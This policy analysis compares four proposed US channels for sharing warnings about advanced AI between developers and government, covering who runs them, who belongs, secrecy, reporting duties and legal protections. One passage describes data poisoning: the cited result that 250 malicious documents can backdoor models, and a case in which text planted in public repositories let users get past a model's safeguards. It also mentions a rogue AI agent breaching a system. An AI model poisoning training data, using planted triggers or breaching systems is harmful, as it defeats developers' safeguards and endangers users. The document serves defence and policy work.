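American officials and think tanks have proposed several permanent bodies through which companies and the government would exchange warnings about advanced AI. Most have not been set up, but four of the designs are detailed enough to compare.

In July 2026 Hersman proposed an AI Threat Fusion Center, where government and frontier developer staff with security clearances would analyse secret intelligence and company reports together.

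The Trump administration announced plans for an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center (AI-ISAC) in its AI Action Plan of July 2025. In most ISACs, member companies from a single sector warn each other of threats. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a report from IAPS, argues that the administration's version covers only infrastructure companies that use AI, and proposes adding AI developers and data centre operators.

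In *The Invisible Backbone* (August 2026), Americans for Responsible Innovation urges the president to designate AI as critical infrastructure. This category covers services, such as electricity and banking, whose loss would seriously harm the country.

The Frontier Security Institute would put a private organisation between developers and the government. It would combine findings from several developers, remove the names and turn the results into advice for officials.

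| | AI Threat Fusion Center | Extended AI-ISAC | Critical-infrastructure designation | Frontier Security Institute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who runs it | Government, in partnership with developers | Department of Homeland Security | A lead agency, preferably CISA | An affiliate of the Center for AI Safety |
| Who belongs | Agencies and frontier developers | Developers, large clouds and agencies | Developers, data centres, chip makers and AI platforms | Developers and federal officials |
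| Secrecy | Classified | Alerts to members, some from secret sources | Mostly unclassified | Findings without names |
| Duty to take part | None | None | Incident reports required | None |
| First risks | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Attacks on developers and their models | Attacks on the whole AI supply chain | Military and national security uses |
| Protection for those who report | Secrecy | Antitrust safe harbour | Existing reporting law | Anonymity |

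Hersman mentions three other think tanks that want something similar. IAPS has proposed a single federal "fusion point" for information on AI risks. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) argues for giving developers national security intelligence, and CNAS recommends more information sharing with the AI industry. Hersman thinks it is time to move from such principles to building an institution.

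### Who would run it

Agencies can give a federal host secrets and act on what it learns, but choosing which agency should be the host is difficult. In February 2026, CISA's Nick Andersen said a draft memo on the AI-ISAC was circulating in the government, with several options still open and no timeline, according to Cybersecurity Dive. No progress since then appears to be public, although the administration announced the plan well over a year ago.

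Andersen said officials wanted to get the AI-ISAC right so that companies would not feel they needed to create a parallel group. A private association had already launched a body with the same name at the Kennedy Space Center, according to EIN Presswire's *Artificial Intelligence Information Sharing & Analysis Center Launches, Kennedy Space Center* (2025). That body is separate from the government's plan.

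The federal AI-ISAC would be the first ISAC to cover a technology instead of a sector, and some people doubt it is needed. As its title suggests, IT-ISAC's *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information* favours using the bodies that companies already belong to. IT-ISAC is one of those bodies, so it has an interest in the outcome. This approach would suit a bank that wants to hear about AI-assisted fraud, since the bank could keep using the financial ISAC, but it is less obvious which existing group would collect reports of attacks on training runs.

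Critical-infrastructure designation would also need a lead agency. Jessica Maksimov, who co-wrote ARI's report, told Johnson (2026) in *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* that she favours CISA because it already looks after eight sectors and works across the government. Matt Hayden, a former Homeland Security official, told Johnson that he expected a turf war. The Commerce and Treasury departments have taken on AI security work under Trump, and CISA has lost many of its staff. A House bill, the BRIDGE AI Act, would let CISA run a pilot programme to recruit AI specialists from companies, universities and national laboratories, according to ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats*.

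A government can also close a channel that it controls. ASPI's *Early Edition* (2026) relays a report in The Telegraph, based on unnamed sources, that the US ordered OpenAI and Anthropic in September 2026 to stop sharing models with Britain's AI Security Institute, then restored access by mid-October. If the sources are right, a government can suspend even a well-regarded channel for weeks without changing the law.

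A private clearinghouse would be harder for officials to shut down, but it cannot declassify warnings or issue orders. The Frontier Security Institute also plans to develop military tests of AI models with Scale AI, a company that sells data and testing services to developers and the government. Developers might wonder whether a body with such partners is neutral enough to hold their most sensitive findings.

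### Which risks come first, and who belongs

The choice of members depends largely on which danger the designers had in mind. Hersman expects cyber threats to become less central as models become more capable in biology. Her center would help developers design the filters that block dangerous requests, and would show agencies how hostile users interact with a model. This work needs people with very high clearances at a handful of companies. Data centre builders and chip makers can add little to judging whether someone is trying to make a pathogen.

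Banerjee and Aarne are more worried about data poisoning, in which an attacker plants material in a model's training data so that the model later misbehaves. They cite an experiment in which Anthropic researchers needed only 250 malicious documents to insert a backdoor in models of various sizes, up to 13 billion parameters. Those models are small by current standards, so the result may not hold for frontier models. In a 2025 case outside the laboratory, a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed text in public code repositories that the Chinese developer DeepSeek used for training, and users could then get past the resulting model's safeguards.

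Sharing should work well against data poisoning because developers train on much of the same public data, so the first to find poisoned data could help the others avoid it. An attacker could also tamper with training data through the machines that hold it, which is a good reason to include data centre operators.

The proposed members are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI; the cloud businesses of Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle; and the NSA, the FBI, CISA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. Banerjee and Aarne do not name any neoclouds, chip makers or hardware security specialists. Their general description covers "data center operators", so neoclouds could presumably join later, but including hardware companies would require changing the design.

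ARI proposes the broadest scope, from chip design to the platforms that deliver AI to customers. It would also include power lines, communications links and other outside infrastructure if they were built specifically for AI computing or had become an inherent part of it. Neoclouds and chip security companies would therefore almost certainly belong, but a company that makes cooling units for many kinds of building might not.

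A president might not accept such a broad sector. CISA's criteria are whether the companies form a coherent group, whether losing their services would have severe effects, whether existing rules leave a gap, and whether coordination would help. In 2024 the Biden administration declined to add space systems as a sector, partly because they were already part of many other sectors. It also declined to add the bioeconomy, because the risks were not distinctive enough.

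ARI replies that no existing authority covers AI's risks at the necessary scale, and that poisoned training data and stolen model weights have no close equivalent elsewhere. This is a strong argument that AI's risks are distinctive, but a weaker answer to concerns about overlap with existing sectors, because most developers and cloud companies already fit within information technology, one of the 16 sectors. Hayden thinks frontier models will eventually count as critical infrastructure, but possibly through one of those sectors. The House's SECURE IT Act would write Homeland Security's responsibility for the IT sector into law, which might make this route easier.

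### Secret briefings or plain warnings

Hersman wants a classified channel that carries information both ways. This is the best arrangement for facts that lose most of their value without the secret details, such as which step is holding up a weapons programme. It also reduces the risk of a leak by limiting the audience.

ARI proposes that the intelligence agencies write assessments of the risks to the AI sector and share them with industry "as permitted by law and regulation". This condition leaves today's classification rules in place, so a neocloud might receive a useful general assessment but no details about the equipment in its own building.

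Banerjee and Aarne propose that agencies share profiles of attackers, unpublished software flaws and alerts about ongoing operations. Much of this would start out secret, so somebody would have to prepare versions that members could use. They suggest a way to do this elsewhere in their report, where they propose that government teams try to break into developers' systems, keep the full results classified, and share anonymised lessons with all participating companies. Developers could then fix a common weakness without learning which rival had it.

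### What made companies comply in other industries

Only one of the four designs includes a legal duty to report. Mitch and colleagues at RAND studied security rules in other industries to see how much such duties matter. The electricity industry is perhaps the closest to AI's present situation. In 1965 a power failure in Ontario left more than 30 million people in Canada and the north-eastern United States without electricity. The industry responded with voluntary reliability standards, which some companies never fully followed. After an even larger blackout in 2003, Congress gave the industry's standards body the power to penalise companies. The industry still drafts the standards, but a federal regulator approves and enforces them.

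Outside checks also made a difference. Defence contractors used to certify their own cybersecurity. In 2019, auditors examined a sample and found that some lacked even multifactor login. Many contractors now need an independent assessment to remain eligible for contracts. Health care providers also assessed themselves in the early years of America's medical privacy law. When officials began auditing them, they found that many lacked basic safeguards.

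An overseer needs enough staff, though. The medical privacy office covers more than a million organisations and at one point had only 60 investigators. Delays in the federal programme that approves cloud services led some agencies to use services without approval. Homeland Security went more than a decade without updating its cybersecurity guidance for the chemical industry, and Congress let the programme expire in 2023.

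These cases support compulsory safeguards more directly than compulsory reporting. An inspector can check whether a company uses multifactor login, but would have trouble discovering that a developer had withheld an alarming test result. Mitch and colleagues also had too little public data to say which approach produced the best security. The cases do suggest that a voluntary channel will miss some companies, and that these may well be the ones with the most to hide.

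ARI wants designation to bring AI companies under the 2022 incident-reporting law, which would make some reporting mandatory. The effect may be smaller than ARI hopes. The law's draft rule already covers larger information technology companies, probably including most frontier developers, and it does not require companies to report test results.

In October 2026 the administration said it now required AI companies to disclose incidents involving their models immediately, according to ASPI, which cites Axios. No published law or rule appears to support this demand, so it is unclear what would happen to a company that refused. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, has called for a legal duty to tell the victim when a rogue AI agent breaches a system. Under such a duty, the Australian government would probably have received its warning about the Medicare portal sooner.

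Banerjee and Aarne suggest introducing their government break-in exercises gradually. One or two developers would volunteer in the first year and two or three more in the second. By the third, participation could become mandatory for developers with large federal contracts or critical-infrastructure status. A reporting duty could expand in the same way, which would give the agency time to learn to handle reports before it received many.

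### What protects those who report

All the voluntary designs rely on the 2015 information-sharing law. CNAS (2026) says the same of the administration's AI plans in general. Congress has repeatedly extended the law for only short periods, which makes it a weak basis for a permanent body.

Banerjee and Aarne ask Homeland Security to create a safe harbour for developers that tell each other about attacks such as data poisoning, because existing antitrust exemptions may not cover this sharing. The department could explain how it interprets the 2015 law, but its interpretation would not bind the courts, and only Congress could create a new antitrust exemption.

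Designation would give AI companies less legal protection than it once would have. In July 2026 CISA set up ANCHOR-CI, a system of councils in which agencies and infrastructure companies discuss threats, for an initial two years (Edwards, 2026, *CISA Forms ANCHOR-CI Framework to Strengthen Critical Infrastructure Security*). An older council system protected participants from liability, so executives could discuss incidents without much fear of regulators or antitrust lawsuits. The new system omits this protection, according to Health-ISAC's *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants*. In February FDD (2026), a Washington think tank, had urged the Department of Homeland Security to explain how the old and new protections would compare. An AI council would presumably meet under the new rules, so its members might consult lawyers and share little.

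The Frontier Security Institute would protect developers by removing their names from reports. Anonymity works well when hundreds of companies report similar problems, but there are only about half a dozen leading American developers. If a report describes a capability that only one model is known to have, readers can guess the source. Waiting until several developers had seen the same problem would hide the source better but delay the warning.

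Protection can also come from investigating incidents without assigning blame. The ROOT CAUSE Act, another of the House bills, would create a board inside CISA to investigate major cyber incidents, including attacks linked to AI. The board could recommend changes but not enforce them, and nobody would face civil or criminal liability based on its findings. A developer might speak more openly to the board than to a regulator. But the board would start work only after a major incident, so it could not replace a channel for early warnings.

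### A warning about cooling equipment

Suppose an intelligence agency learns that a foreign service can tamper with the controller in a certain cooling unit. The agency knows that several neoclouds have bought the unit but not which of their sites use it. Its warning would be handled very differently under the fusion center, the extended AI-ISAC and critical-infrastructure designation. None of the proposals sets a delivery time for such a warning, so the times below are rough estimates.

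| | AI Threat Fusion Center | Extended AI-ISAC | Critical-infrastructure designation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who could receive it | Cleared staff at frontier developers | Member developers and large clouds | Neoclouds, other data centres and perhaps the manufacturer |
| In what form | Secret briefing with technical details | Alert naming the unit, without the source | Unclassified alert from the lead agency |
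| How soon | Within days | Days or weeks | Days or weeks, longer if the agency must first find the sites |
| Who could act | Developers that rent from the neoclouds | Members that use the same unit | The neoclouds |

The fusion center would deliver the warning fastest, but to the wrong people. A cleared security officer at a developer could learn exactly how the attack works and move the company's most sensitive work to another site. She could not tell the neocloud why the company was moving the work, so the faulty controller would stay in place and leave the other tenants exposed. The agency might not use the center for this warning, because Hersman wants the center to concentrate on weapons of mass destruction.

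Before sharing the alert through the AI-ISAC, the agency would have to remove anything that revealed its source. Amazon or Microsoft could then search for the unit in its own buildings the same day. The neoclouds would receive the alert only if a member forwarded it, which the rules might not allow. Many ISACs label their warnings using the Traffic Light Protocol. Under its "amber" label, a company may share a warning with its own staff and clients who need to know, but not with its suppliers. A neocloud is a supplier to the developers that rent from it, so they could not forward an amber alert to it. A "green" label would permit forwarding within the wider community, but more people would then see the warning.

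Of the three designs, only designation would reach the neoclouds by default. The lead agency could write to every data centre operator in the sector and advise them to disconnect the controller from outside networks until the manufacturer had a fix. The operators would not need to know how the government found out. But the agency would need a list of operators, and ARI complains that nobody has yet mapped the AI sector's assets. The agency could ask the manufacturer for a list of its customers, unless it suspected that the manufacturer was involved.

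The Frontier Security Institute would be little help here. Its service is meant mainly to pass developers' findings to officials, and the institute does not mention cloud builders or hardware companies in describing its work.

Even with the best of these channels, the neocloud might need the controller's remote connection to keep the chips from overheating, and a replacement could take months to arrive. An alert would be much more useful if it named an engineer who could say which connections were safe to cut, but none of the three proposals specifies who that would be.

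### Smaller companies without cleared staff

The fusion center Hersman describes has no obvious place for a neocloud or a small hardware company. Each would need staff with high clearances, which are hard to get without a government contract. Frontier developers could pass on some of the center's information by changing what they demand from suppliers, but suppliers can easily refuse a demand that comes without a reason, especially when chips are scarce and other customers are waiting.

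An AI-ISAC can include companies without clearances, because one cleared person can serve many members. The financial industry's ISAC placed staff with top secret clearances at Homeland Security's cyber operations centre, where they could attend secret briefings and ask for versions that banks were allowed to see. A similar analyst for AI could point out that a warning about a power unit mattered to neoclouds. She would need to know the equipment well, and the members would have to pay her. ISACs often charge membership fees, so a small firmware company might not join unless the government or the larger members covered its share.

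Designation would not require clearances for ordinary warnings either. Johnson reports that companies in a critical-infrastructure sector can get help with incidents, security software and threat intelligence from the government, often for free. This would help a neocloud with a small security team more than it would help Microsoft. But designation also brings paperwork. Mitch and colleagues found that small health care providers struggled to complete the risk assessments required by the medical privacy law because they lacked the expertise. They recommend scaling duties to a company's size and the risk it poses. ARI would similarly give the most important companies priority for help, which could leave a small neocloud near the end of the queue even if one of its tenants was running a frontier model.

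Small companies also need a way to send warnings. A firmware security company that finds signs of tampering in a customer's server may be the first to see a foreign operation. It would not belong to the fusion center or, under the present membership list, to the AI-ISAC. If a lead agency were designated, the company could call it, but its contract might bar it from naming the customer, and none of the four designs would clearly lift that restriction.
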